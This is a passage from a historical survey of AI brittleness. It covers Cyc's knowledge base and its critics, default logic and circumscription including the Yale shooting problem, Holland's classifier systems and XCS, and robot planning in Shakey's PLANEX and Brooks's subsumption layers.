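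Deciding when to look for exceptions is harder. The paper proposed generating them either when an expert enters a rule or when the expert system gets "stuck". But MYCIN printed a prescription for the cholera patient without getting stuck. Broad knowledge is sometimes enough to detect a problem. If the knowledge base restricts diseases to living things, an entry for a car violates the restriction, and the skin program can stop there. A cholera patient violates no such restriction, because the patient is a person with a bacterial infection. To catch that case, Cyc would have needed something to prompt it to check what happens after treatment.

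### Copy and edit, and medicine as warfare

The same knowledge was supposed to make Cyc easier to enlarge. Lenat and colleagues borrowed Marvin Minsky's observation that people seldom learn something wholly new. They find something similar that they already know and note the differences, which is why a child might ask whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. Builders of expert systems were already doing a simple version of this, called copy and edit, because it is often quicker to copy and change an existing rule or frame than to write a new one. Someone adding patients to Cyc could copy the frame for students, since both are people who receive a service, and someone adding Britannia metal could start from pewter.

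A program with two hundred entries offers little to copy, but each new entry improves the chance of finding a close match. If that held at scale, Cyc would avoid XCON's problem of becoming harder to change as it grew. A copied frame is also more likely to use its slots in the same sense as the original, so copying helps a large team stay consistent.

Analogy could take over some of the editing. The paper's main example compares medicine with warfare. Suppose that Cyc already contains a mapping in which bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers, infection to invasion, and drugs to weapons. It can then look for anything on one side that has no counterpart on the other. Bacteria have a slot for the drugs they are susceptible to, while enemy soldiers have no slot for weapons, so Cyc proposes one called susceptibleToWeapons. The new slot needs an entry for the kind of thing it applies to, and Cyc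 can fill this in by translating into medicine and back:

makesSenseFor(susceptibleToWeapons)
= analogue(makesSenseFor(susceptibleToDrugs))
= analogue(Bacteria)
= EnemySoldiers

The comparison can also suggest rules. If Cyc has a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within but no medical equivalent, it can propose one and substitute most of the medical terms for the military ones. The comparison might also give ideas to a doctor who has run out of them. The paper's suggestions were to contain the infection, or to give it some minor chances in order to learn from its behaviour.

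All of this produces candidates that a person or program has to test. Analogies work, on Lenat and colleagues' account, because the similarities people notice often have a shared cause that has also produced others they haven't noticed. Without a shared cause, a similarity is only a coincidence, as when juries have twelve members and doughnuts come in twelves. They also warned that a comparison may be helpful in one situation and a fatal trap in a nearly identical one, as when someone treats nuclear weapons like conventional ones. The warfare comparison would be a trap with cholera, because it suggests stronger weapons against the bacteria when the urgent need is to replace the patient's fluids. A program could arrive at fluid replacement through the idea of supplying a besieged garrison, but only if it had some reason to prefer that part of the comparison.

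### From frames to logic and contexts

Frames soon proved too restrictive. A slot relates one thing to one value, which suits "the capital of Texas is Austin" but is awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio". Lenat (1995) explained in *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* that frames also made it hard to express beliefs about other people's wishes, statements using words like "every" and "some", and statements about other statements. The group moved to a language based on predicate logic, in which a statement can relate any number of things and apply to everything of a given kind.

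The 1985 paper contains a good example of the everyday reasoning that such a language has to support. It came from McCarthy and consists of two sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader can tell at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and that he heard about the death, though neither sentence mentions this. Four ordinary facts are almost enough to derive both conclusions:

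1. People react to an event only if they are conscious of it.
2. To be conscious of an event, a person must be alive and must witness it or hear of it.
3. Nobody can be in two places at once.
4. Each person lives for one continuous stretch of time.

In logical notation, the first becomes something like ∀p ∀e (ReactsTo(p, e) → ConsciousOf(p, e)), meaning that for any person p and event e, if p reacts to e, then p is conscious of e.

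The program must first assume, as a reader would, that Wellington was sad because of the death. By fact 1, he was then conscious of it, and by fact 2, he was alive and had either seen it or heard of it. If the knowledge base places him in England at the time, then by fact 3 he was not on St Helena, so he heard of it. Napoleon was dead by then and, by fact 4, could not come back to life, so Wellington outlived him. To explain why the news was likely to reach Wellington, the group had to add that people publicise what famous people do. They then had to add why people pass on news at all, which led them to write out a hierarchy of human motives that included curiosity and showing off.

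Almost every such fact has exceptions. You can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, but a heart surgeon can see the heart during an operation, and nobody can see the nose in a dark room. Cyc originally attached a numerical certainty factor to each assertion, much as MYCIN did. This became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, because any two numbers can be compared, whether or not their authors meant them to be. Builders of expert systems were already adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule slightly outrank another. Lenat replaced most of the numbers with assertions that were true by default and explicit statements that one assertion was less likely than another. To settle a question, Cyc gathered the arguments for and against an answer and compared them.

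The group also divided the knowledge base into contexts, each with its own assumptions, for example that people are awake and healthy and have enough light. "You cannot see anything" can be true in the context of total darkness without contradicting the assertion about noses. An assertion can move to another context if the assumptions that the two do not share go with it. Lenat used the term micro-theories for sets of assertions that handle the common cases of a difficult subject such as time or causation, each in its own context. The group therefore did not have to find one theory of time that worked everywhere. However, Cyc had to pick the right context, and a surprise is often a sign that the context has changed.

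### Ten years planned, forty years spent

Under the 1985 paper's timetable, a small team would first encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the common sense that each took for granted. Between 1988 and 1993, ten to fifty less specialised staff would add the remaining 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing. At a paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years. The team also expected articles to require fewer new common-sense frames over time. In 1985 an average article required dozens, and they guessed that this would drop to one for every ten articles.

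According to Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, Lenat and Guha's 1990 book put the chance of success at 50 to 60 per cent at best, but also predicted a system with human breadth and depth of knowledge by the early twenty-first century. Lenat reported in 1995 that the project had taken a person-century of work. Cycorp, the company that took over the work after it left MCC, referred to tens of millions of rules in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021). Liu (2025), in *Cyc*, a long history of the project that Liu called an obituary, put the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

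| | Plan or starting point | Reported in 1995 | Liu's totals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | about 10 years | 11 years | 40 years |
| Labour | about 150 person-years for the bulk of the encyclopedia | about 100 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Size | about 10,000 frames after the first 400 articles | about 100,000 concepts and 1 million hand-written assertions | 30 million rules |
| Money | initial budget of $50 million | not given | $200 million |

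The sizes are not strictly comparable, and Lenat thought the number of assertions was a misleading measure. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations, and one general rule that different occupations are usually unconnected replaced up to a million specific rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A better-organised knowledge base could therefore contain fewer assertions.

Lenat had wanted to "prime the pump" by entering knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to learn from text, and in 1995 he believed it was close to that point. Forty years after the project began, Liu saw no evidence that Cyc had reached intellectual maturity. The 1985 paper had also proposed two direct tests of its remedy for brittleness: connecting expert systems to Cyc to measure how much their performance improved, and counting how often analogy helped them handle situations in which they would otherwise have failed.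 No published results from either test have turned up.

Cyc did find uses. A 1995 prototype searched databases for violations of common sense, such as employees who were hired before they were born or who were their own emergency contacts. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lucid, a company set up to market Cyc, was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to explain its reasoning for each patient it selected. The developers had to add new medical information to the knowledge base for this. However, the history of the project found that all the known commercial uses relied on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval.

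### What outsiders could test

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to try Cyc. He visited in 1994 with a prepared list of questions. Stanford Magazine later reported that he thought neither Cyc's knowledge nor its reasoning matched the claims made for it. According to the essay *CYC: Building HAL*, he found the demonstration impressive in some respects, but the system seemed unstable outside a narrow range of behaviour, and he never got to ask his questions.

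That was a single short session with an early version of Cyc. A later mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, considers whether a larger Cyc would have done better. By then it had 1.4 million assertions, about three times as many as when Pratt visited. The post doubts that this was enough, since Pratt had seen less than a third of the coverage that Lenat's reports had led him to expect. Its figures imply that Cyc had a little under half a million assertions in 1994, but Lenat reported roughly a million the following year. Redundancies may explain some of the difference, because the staff had cut the database to a quarter of its size shortly before Pratt's visit.

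Ernest Davis of New York University, who works on commonsense reasoning himself, explained in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) why nobody had settled the matter since. He pointed out that a translation program can be scored on its translations, whereas Cyc has no particular task. Its assertions are probably nearly all true, because people wrote them, but it is unclear how much of common sense they cover, and nobody has a list of common sense to check them against. Outsiders also found the system hard to use and harder to inspect. The public version of 2012 had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of which only classified things.

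Davis wrote that the AI community generally regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure, and that researchers in need of everyday knowledge turned to almost anything else, such as Wikipedia or the word database WordNet. He didn't take this as proof that Cyc was worthless, since its customers had kept paying for thirty years, but he found the number of published examples astonishingly small. He also suspected that giving a reasoner the right rules was easier than keeping it from being distracted by the wrong ones, a problem that more knowledge makes worse. Lenat and Feigenbaum had assumed that this needed no separate solution because control was only more knowledge. A program could try a strategy, monitor its progress and switch when some piece of knowledge suggested it. A machine needs this kind of control to keep its overall aim in view, and the published examples of Cyc offer little evidence about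 whether Cyc had it.

### The philosophers' objections

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, objected to the plan itself in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He thought Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from broad intuitions to a detailed programme with almost nothing in between. He also argued that a statement's meaning depends partly on the situation of whoever uses it, and that an encyclopedia doesn't take part in any situation. In a passage about the basic categories of things, which Copeland quoted, he complained that the group proposed "to accomplish what others spend lives on" in a fairly short time.

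Lenat and Feigenbaum's answer relied on a claim from their 1987 paper, that AI is an empirical science whose ideas need testing on large problems. If intelligence required something that hand-written knowledge lacked, building Cyc was a way to find out. That is a fair defence of starting the project, but a less convincing defence of the way it went, because experimenters have to report results and a failure could have many causes. Copeland made the point about failure, arguing that the project might collapse under its own difficulty and leave everyone little wiser about its assumptions.

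In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed reviews of the 1990 book, including one by Charles Elkan and Russell Greiner, with a reply by Guha and Lenat. The book mostly covered architecture, so the reviewers had a limited basis for judging Cyc's knowledge. Its dust jacket credited Lenat and Guha with the second edition of a handbook for "ontological engineers", dated 1997. They said the publisher had meant this as a joke, but they thought the field needed something like it. Davis noted in 2016 that no edition had appeared.

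Copeland examined particular solutions in Cyc, including its treatment of a substance as the set of all its instances. Gold, for example, was the set of all gold nuggets, rings, teeth and so on. If all gold except Copeland's gold teeth vanished, gold would be the same thing as the set of those teeth. This may not matter to an engineer, since few databases will ever be used to reason about the disappearance of gold. Copeland conceded that such flaws would matter little while the knowledge base was small, but predicted that they would cause trouble as it grew.

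His objection to Cyc's treatment of causes is more damaging, because it concerns an ordinary inference. An assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda in the head. Cyc assumes by default that loaded guns stay loaded and that living people stay alive. Both assumptions can't hold here, so either the gun stayed loaded and Freda is dead, or it somehow became unloaded and she is alive. Guha's solution was to prefer the version whose changes Cyc could explain. The knowledge base included a statement that being shot with a loaded gun causes death, but nothing that would cause the gun to become unloaded, so the preferred version is the one in which Freda is dead.

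Copeland pointed out that this works only until somebody adds that removing the bullets unloads a gun. Cyc then has a possible cause for each change and no reason to choose between them. Requiring the cause to appear in the story doesn't help, because the question is whether Freda was shot with a *loaded* gun. So adding a true piece of common sense would make Cyc lose a conclusion it had reached correctly without it. Lenat's preference for many small theories over one general solution offers a partial defence, since a context can leave out facts that cause trouble, but somebody has to know in advance which facts those are.

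### Joining Cyc to language models

Lenat had long maintained that a machine could not start by learning from text. His 1995 article used the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Here "they" means the police, but if "feared" were changed to "advocated", it would mean the demonstrators. He wrote that statistics could not resolve such cases. Language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it, have since undercut that claim. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) still agreed wholeheartedly that a useful AI must have a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, though the two had differed over how to encode and use it.

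Lenat's last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, proposed combining Cyc with language models. Language models are fluent and cover almost any subject, but they state falsehoods as readily as truths. Cyc can show each step of an argument and where each premise came from, but people had to write its knowledge by hand. A language model could therefore suggest new assertions for Cyc, which people or Cyc itself would check. Cyc could test a model's claims against its knowledge base and reject those it could disprove. It could also supply explanations that an auditor could follow, and generate training text for the models consisting of large numbers of true statements that nobody bothers to write down.

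Most of these proposals depend on accurate translation between English and logic, which had been an obstacle for Cyc from the beginning. Gaps in Cyc's knowledge would also limit them, because Cyc can reject a false claim only if it contains knowledge that contradicts the claim. Lenat died a month after the paper appeared, and there appears to be no published trial of Cyc with a language model.

Other researchers have tried a similar division of labour without Cyc. In *LINC* (2023), Theo Olausson and colleagues had a language model translate the premises and conclusion of a reasoning problem into logic, then passed them to a theorem prover. With this method, GPT-4 was considerably more accurate on one set of artificial problems, but its accuracy stayed about the same on another set written in more natural English. A common error was to leave out facts too obvious to state. For example, a problem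 might include the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because the translation omitted the fact that Harry was a person.

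## Logics for exceptions and rules that evolve, 1980–1995

Copeland's story of Freda and the loaded gun, which he used to criticize Cyc, is a version of a puzzle logicians had worked on since 1986. They wanted a program to draw ordinary conclusions without first checking everything that might be unusual about a case. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, doubted that people should write the rules at all, and designed programs that changed their own rules based on the results. Neither approach needed a store of knowledge as large as Cyc's.

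### What stays the same and what could go wrong

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed the frame problem, which is that a logical description of an action has to cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with one rule that painting an object gives it the new colour and another that moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. A program with only these rules can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. A programmer could add statements that moving doesn't change colour and painting doesn't change position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with 100 actions and 100 properties would need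 nearly 10,000 such statements.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates it with crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Someone can always think of another requirement, so a program that had to verify them all before acting would never act.

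Both problems require rules that hold unless there is evidence against them. Ordinary logic can't express such rules, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. For example, the rule "moving an object doesn't change its colour" is false if someone moves the object into a pot of paint. In ordinary logic, this new fact would contradict the old conclusion without removing it. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted an issue to logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn.

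### Birds, penguins and a bridge upstream

One of them came from Raymond Reiter of the University of British Columbia, who had first set it out in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979). His default rule for birds is:

bird(x) : M flies(x) / flies(x)

The part before the colon is what the program must already believe, M means "it is consistent to assume that", and the part after the slash is the conclusion. So if the program believes that x is a bird, and nothing it believes implies that x can't fly, it concludes that x can fly.

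If the knowledge base contains only the fact that Tweety is a bird, the program cannot derive that Tweety doesn't fly, so it concludes by default that Tweety flies. When someone adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins can't fly, ordinary deduction gives ¬flies(Tweety), meaning that Tweety doesn't fly. This contradicts the default rule's assumption, so the rule no longer applies and the program drops its earlier conclusion, without anyone having to edit the rule about birds.

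However, the rule depends on what the program believes, and if the program hasn't been told that Tweety is a penguin, it concludes that Tweety flies. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (2011), in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, argued that Reiter had therefore formalised something different from "most birds fly". "Most birds fly" can be true even if five birds in every hundred can't, whereas Reiter's rule, read as a statement, is true only if the program has evidence about every bird that can't fly.

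Defaults can also conflict. Richard Nixon was both a Republican and a Quaker. If most Republicans are hawks and most Quakers are doves, a program can apply either default to him, but applying one blocks the other. Reiter's logic then yields two extensions, which are alternative sets of beliefs that are each consistent and use every applicable default. Denecker and colleagues thought it more rational to apply neither default, since at least one must be wrong about Nixon.

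McCarthy reached the same conclusions about birds by another route. His 1982 draft *A Bird Can Fly* replied to Marvin Minsky, who had used birds and their endless exceptions to argue that logic was unsuitable for common sense. McCarthy's rule was:

bird(x) ∧ ¬prevented(x) → flies(x)

Circumscription can handle the rule that a bird flies unless something prevents it. Other statements put ostriches, penguins and dead birds in the "prevented" category. Circumscription adds the assumption that the category contains only what the facts force into it. The category then covers exactly the ostriches, the penguins and the dead birds, so a living canary can fly. If someone reports that a bird called Tom can't fly, without giving a reason, the category grows to include Tom, and the canary can still fly.

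In the rowboat example, the program likewise assumes that nothing prevents the crossing unless its facts imply otherwise, and it withdraws this assumption if it learns of a leak. Donald Perlis of the Maryland group later complained that nobody can list the exceptions in advance, but circumscription at least lets a program act on an incomplete list. McCarthy called it a rule of conjecture because its conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. As a precaution, a program could look for more facts before acting. McCarthy relied on further rules, written for each subject, to determine when to make or withdraw such assumptions.

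Circumscription could also hinder improvisation. McCarthy imagined giving someone the old puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat for two. The person suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. Nothing in the puzzle excludes a bridge, but circumscription does, as a puzzle requires. At a real river, someone with a leaking boat should look for a bridge. McCarthy recognised this, and wrote that one would then treat the result of circumscription only as a hypothesis. His logic allows a program to revise that hypothesis but doesn't prompt it to look for the bridge.

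### The Yale shooting problem

In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott tested whether the new logics could solve the frame problem, as many researchers had assumed. Drew McDermott (not the McDermott of XCON) had helped to invent one of these logics. They published a revised version as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

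Their example has the same three events as Freda's story: loading, waiting and shooting. Four statements describe the case:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting with a loaded gun kills the person, which is an abnormal change to the fact that the person is alive.
4. Every fact survives every event unless the change is abnormal.

Circumscription then keeps abnormal changes to a minimum. It turns out that there are two ways to do this.

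| | After loading | After waiting | After the shot | Abnormal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended answer | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unintended answer | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | waiting unloads the gun |

The unintended answer comes from reasoning backwards. If the program first assumes that nothing abnormal happens at the shot, the person survives, so the gun can't have been loaded by then. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Each answer requires one abnormal change. Since the program can conclude only what is true in both answers, it can conclude only that the person is either alive or dead at the end.

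Hanks and McDermott got the same pair of answers from Reiter's logic and from McDermott's own. This surprised them, because in cases like Nixon's two different rules conflict, while here a single default conflicted with itself when applied at different times. In a message to them, *temporal reasoning and default logic* (1986), McCarthy conceded that circumscription combined with his existing theories of abnormality sometimes failed to do what he wanted. He wasn't yet sure which of the two needed changing.

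Yoav Shoham proposed that a program should assume normality in order of time, so that abnormal changes happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded during the wait and the person dies. Hanks and McDermott accepted this for their example but pointed out that it would be less reasonable if several years passed before the shot. The method also does badly at explaining events that have already happened. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) mentions the usual example, the stolen car problem, in which a driver parks a car and later finds it gone. A program that delays abnormal changes concludes that the theft happened at the last moment. This is a serious weakness for coping with the unexpected, because finding out what went wrong usually involves working backwards.

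Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, suggested that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose. On this view, shooting someone with a loaded gun is an abnormal change whether or not it happens in the story. Supposing that waiting unloads the gun therefore adds a second abnormality without removing the first. The philosopher John Pollock's program OSCAR, described in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, instead gave inferences from known causes priority over the assumption that things stay as they are.

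Reiter eventually found a solution in ordinary logic, without defaults. For each property, the programmer writes one statement that covers every way the property can change. For the gun, it might be:

loaded after action a ↔ a is loading, or the gun was loaded before a and a is not unloading

Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so the gun remains loaded. One statement for each property replaces the thousands that the frame problem seemed to require. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, accepted that this solved the problem of representing what stays the same, but considered inferring it a separate problem. The solution also assumes that the programmer knows every way the property can change. If the programmer forgot that a gun can jam and drop its bullets, the program can prove that the gun is still loaded after the bullets have fallen out.

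Hayes had written that the shooting story never seemed to him to be a problem. Shanahan (1998), in *Research methodology*, replied that it is a test any solution to the frame problem should pass. By that standard the research succeeded, and the technical problem is more or less solved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

These successes do not answer a broader criticism from Hanks and McDermott, who argued that researchers were choosing a preferred answer on other grounds and then finding an axiom that produced it. This is possible when everyone already knows that the person should die, but in an unforeseen situation nobody has supplied the right answer beforehand. The program also has to decide which facts to reconsider. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. If it is making tea, it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard,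 it can now reach the shelf underneath. The robot's aim determines which of these consequences is relevant, and default rules don't supply that aim. Default rules also specify which conclusions a program should reach without allowing for the time it takes to reach them, a limitation that active logic later addressed.

### Rules that bid and pay

In his 1986 chapter "Escaping Brittleness", Holland proposed learning as the remedy. He wanted a program to handle a new situation by combining rules that each fitted part of it. One of his examples was a red Saab at the side of the road with a flat tyre. Most drivers haven't learned a rule for that exact scene, but they know about cars, roadsides and flat tyres.

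Holland called his rules classifiers. They respond to messages, which are strings of 0s and 1s from sensors or other rules. A rule's condition may also contain the symbol #, which matches either digit, so 011# matches both 0110 and 0111. A rule that matches can post its own message, which may trigger another rule or make the system act.

Each rule has a strength, a number that reflects how much it has earned. When several rules match, they compete by bidding part of their strength. A simple version of the formula is:

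bid = 0.1 × specificity × strength

Specificity is the share of positions in the condition that are not #. Suppose rule A has just posted the message 0110. Rule B, with condition 011# and strength 200, bids 0.1 × 0.75 × 200 = 15. Rule C, with condition 0### and strength 400, bids 0.1 × 0.25 × 400 = 10. If the highest bid wins, B pays 15 to A, whose message triggered it, and posts its own message. That message triggers rule D, whose condition has no # and whose strength is 180. D has no competitor, so it pays its bid of 18 to B and acts. The action brings a reward of 50 from outside.

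| Rule | Strength before | Paid | Received | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 15 | 115 |
| B | 200 | 15 | 18 | 203 |
| C | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| D | 180 | 18 | 50 | 212 |

The table leaves out whatever A paid for its own trigger. Holland called the scheme a bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire. Only D receives the reward, but its payments strengthen the rule that triggered it. If D's action had earned nothing, D would have dropped to 162 and bid only 16.2 the next time, leaving less for B.

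B beat the stronger C because it was more specific. C is in effect a default and B an exception to it, much like the rules about birds and penguins, but here nobody has to write the exception. A genetic algorithm, a search method that Holland modelled on biological evolution, produces new rules from strong ones. It might cut the conditions 011# and 1#00 in the middle and swap their second halves, giving 0100 and 1#1#. It also occasionally changes a symbol at random. The new rules replace weak ones and must then gain strength in the same way as any other rule.

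### Short successes and long chains

Classifier systems learned useful behaviour from very poor starting rules. In 1978 Holland and Judith Reitman's early system learned to run a simple maze, and what it learned helped it in another maze. In 1983 David Goldberg trained one to operate a simulated gas pipeline and detect leaks. Classifier systems did less well on larger problems. One from the early 1990s, tested on a set of 20,000 images of capital letters, identified a little over 80 per cent correctly. A simpler method, which gave each image the label of the most similar stored example, got well over 90 per cent right on the same data.

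Tasks that required many steps before any reward were especially difficult. With the numbers above, D's strength stops rising at 500, where its bid equals the reward of 50. D needs 18 successful passes to get within a tenth of that level. B can't receive its full share until D is paying it, and A depends on B in the same way, so the early rules in a long chain stay weak for a long time. The genetic algorithm may meanwhile delete them for being weak. Long chains also break easily, since a system that picks the right rule nine times out of ten completes a ten-step chain only about 35 per cent of the time.

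Rick Riolo found in simulations that strength could travel, though slowly, along a long chain of rules he had built by hand. Rules that stayed active throughout the task sped this up. But the system still had to discover such a chain before it could strengthen it, and the strengths were its only guide to the overall aim. If the reward moved, the old chain would keep leading to the old place until the losses had passed back along it.

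In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, which addressed another weakness. Suppose one rule earns 1,000 in half of the situations it matches and nothing in the rest, while another always earns 300. A system that breeds from strong rules will favour the first, because its average is higher. XCS stores a predicted reward for each rule and tracks how far off the prediction tends to be. It uses the predictions to choose actions, but breeds from the rules whose predictions are accurate. The rule that always earns 300 therefore survives, and the system can learn separate rules for the two kinds of situation that the other rule lumped together.

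Wilson also had rules compete for reproduction mainly with others that applied to the same situation, so rules for early steps with small rewards no longer competed against rules for final steps with large ones. Among equally accurate rules, the more general ones matched more often and so reproduced more. On a standard test with 64 inputs, XCS found the small set of general rules that covers them all. It also learned short routes to food in a simulated wood. XCS replaced the message list with a simpler method of passing value back from one situation to the previous one. In the late 1990s, Pier Luca Lanzi found that XCS could still fail in mazes with longer routes.

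When no rule matches a situation, XCS copies the situation into a new condition, replaces some of the digits with #, and attaches a random action. A robot that meets the unfamiliar input 1001 might thus acquire the rule "if 1##1, turn left". This crude method works if the robot can turn the wrong way many times without serious harm. A doctor with a single cholera patient can't learn by trial and error like this. A program using Reiter's or McCarthy's logic would do no better if the patient were an exception missing from its facts, since it would treat the patient as a normal case and prescribe the antibiotic.

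A surprise may also go unnoticed in XCS if a general rule matches it. Each rule does predict a reward, however, so XCS can compare the outcome with an expectation. When a rule that has been reliable for a thousand trials suddenly earns nothing, the error is large. XCS then slightly adjusts the rule's prediction and its record of errors. It makes the same kind of adjustment after a bad result due to chance, and it has no separate step to check whether the world has changed.

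## Robots that react and agents that keep to a plan, 1970–2000

A robot that meets a surprise can keep to its plan, repair it, or drop it and respond to whatever is in front of it. If it replans after every small change, it may never finish anything, but without replanning it may keep pushing against a fence. Between 1970 and 2000, researchers built robots that relied mainly on planning or mainly on reacting, measured the trade-off in a simulated world, and let a planning program run a spacecraft.

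### Which part of the plan still applies

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan its own tasks, from 1966 to 1972, according to Nils Nilsson's report *Shakey the Robot* (1984). Shakey had a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. Its planner, STRIPS, chose actions to reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal, much as GPS did. Each action had lists of preconditions, facts to delete from the robot's model of the world and facts to add to it. STRIPS avoided the frame problem by treating every other fact as unchanged.

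Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, tested STRIPS in a world of seven rooms, eight doors and a few boxes. Planning was slow, taking about two minutes for a four-step plan and more than twelve for a seven-step one. Making a new plan after every action would have avoided many difficulties, but they thought it would take too much computing time. Instead they used a second program, PLANEX, which Fikes (1971) had introduced in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. It supervised the plan's execution and worked out after each action how much of the plan was still usable.

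PLANEX did this with a triangle table, which records the facts that each step relies on and where those facts come from. Suppose that the robot is in an office and has to get to a laboratory next door, and the door between them is closed. The plan has three steps: go to the door, open it, go through it. (The 1972 paper describes all three actions, though Shakey couldn't really open doors.) Leaving out permanent facts, such as which rooms the door connects, the table looks like this:

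| | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go to door | robot in office | | | |
| Step 2: open door | door closed | robot at door | | |
| Step 3: go through | robot in office | robot at door | door open | |
| Goal | | | | robot in laboratory |

To check whether it can resume at a given step, PLANEX takes that step's row and all the rows below it, but only the columns to the left of the step's own effects. This block, called a kernel, contains all the facts that the rest of the plan needs but won't produce. The kernel for step 2 is that the door is closed and the robot is in the office, at the door. It doesn't include the door being open, because step 2 opens it.

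After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels backwards from the goal and resumes the plan at the first one that is true. If somebody opens the door while the robot is on its way, the kernel for step 3 is true when the robot arrives, so it skips step 2 and goes through. If a draught then shuts the door before the robot has moved, the first true kernel is the one for step 2, so the robot opens the door. If somebody pushes the robot away from the open door, no kernel is true, because the third requires the robot to be at the door and the first two require the door to be closed. PLANEX then calls STRIPS, which only has to add a step that takes the robot back to the door. Fikes and colleagues found that such a short repair was usually enough.

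They also replaced the names of particular rooms, doors and boxes in a finished plan with variables wherever the plan would still work. If a robot is going through a second room to reach a third and the connecting door is locked, PLANEX may be able to fill in the variables differently and send it through a fourth room. In another example, which they called imaginary, the plan is to push a box under a window and climb on it, but the robot finds a different box already there. PLANEX would use this box and continue, since the table shows what the box was for.

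So Shakey's software kept a record of why each step was in the plan, which gave it a modest form of strategic perspective. But the published procedure doesn't limit the number of attempts. If the door is jammed, the kernel for opening it is true again after every failure, and the robot could keep trying indefinitely. PLANEX also checks its kernels against the robot's model of the world, so it can react to a surprise only if the sensors have recorded it in the model. That requirement was manageable in Shakey's surroundings; Fikes and Nilsson (1993) later called the robot, its surroundings and its tasks "quite simple by today's standards".

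### Brooks's layers

Gat (1998) recalled in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that by the mid-1980s most AI researchers thought a mobile robot needed a sensing system to build a model of the world, a planning system and an execution system. Rodney Brooks of MIT thought this was the wrong way to divide the problem, and described an alternative in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). When sensing, modelling, planning and movement run in sequence, the robot can't do anything until every stage is built, and changing one stage may require changes to those next to it. The model is a particular weakness because real sensors are noisy and often give conflicting readings, which a central model has to reconcile before the robot can act.

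Brooks divided the controller by behaviour, into layers that each connect sensors to motors and produce a complete, if simple, way of behaving. He called this a subsumption architecture. The designer builds and debugs the lowest layer, then leaves it unchanged and adds the next one on top. Every layer consists of small modules that send messages along wires. A higher layer can suppress a message on its way into a lower layer's module and substitute its own, or inhibit a message on its way out, so that nothing gets through for a fixed time.

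Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching anything. One module turns the readings from a ring of twelve sonars into a rough map of nearby obstacles. Another stops the robot if something is straight ahead. A third treats each obstacle as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance, then adds up the forces. If the total force is large enough, a fourth module sends the robot in the direction of that force.

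Layer 1 makes the robot wander. It picks a new heading about every ten seconds and combines it with the forces from layer 0, which bends the path around obstacles. The result suppresses layer 0's own command to run away. Layer 2 makes the robot explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer stops the wandering, looks for a corridor of free space and sends headings towards the far end, tracking the distance covered. Those headings pass through the same obstacle-avoiding module in layer 1, so layer 2 doesn't have to deal with people or chairs. Brooks planned five more layers, for building maps, noticing changes, handling identifiable objects, making plans and reasoning about how things behave. In 1986 he had layers 0 and 1 working and most of layer 2, using sonar in place of the stereo vision meant to find the corridors.

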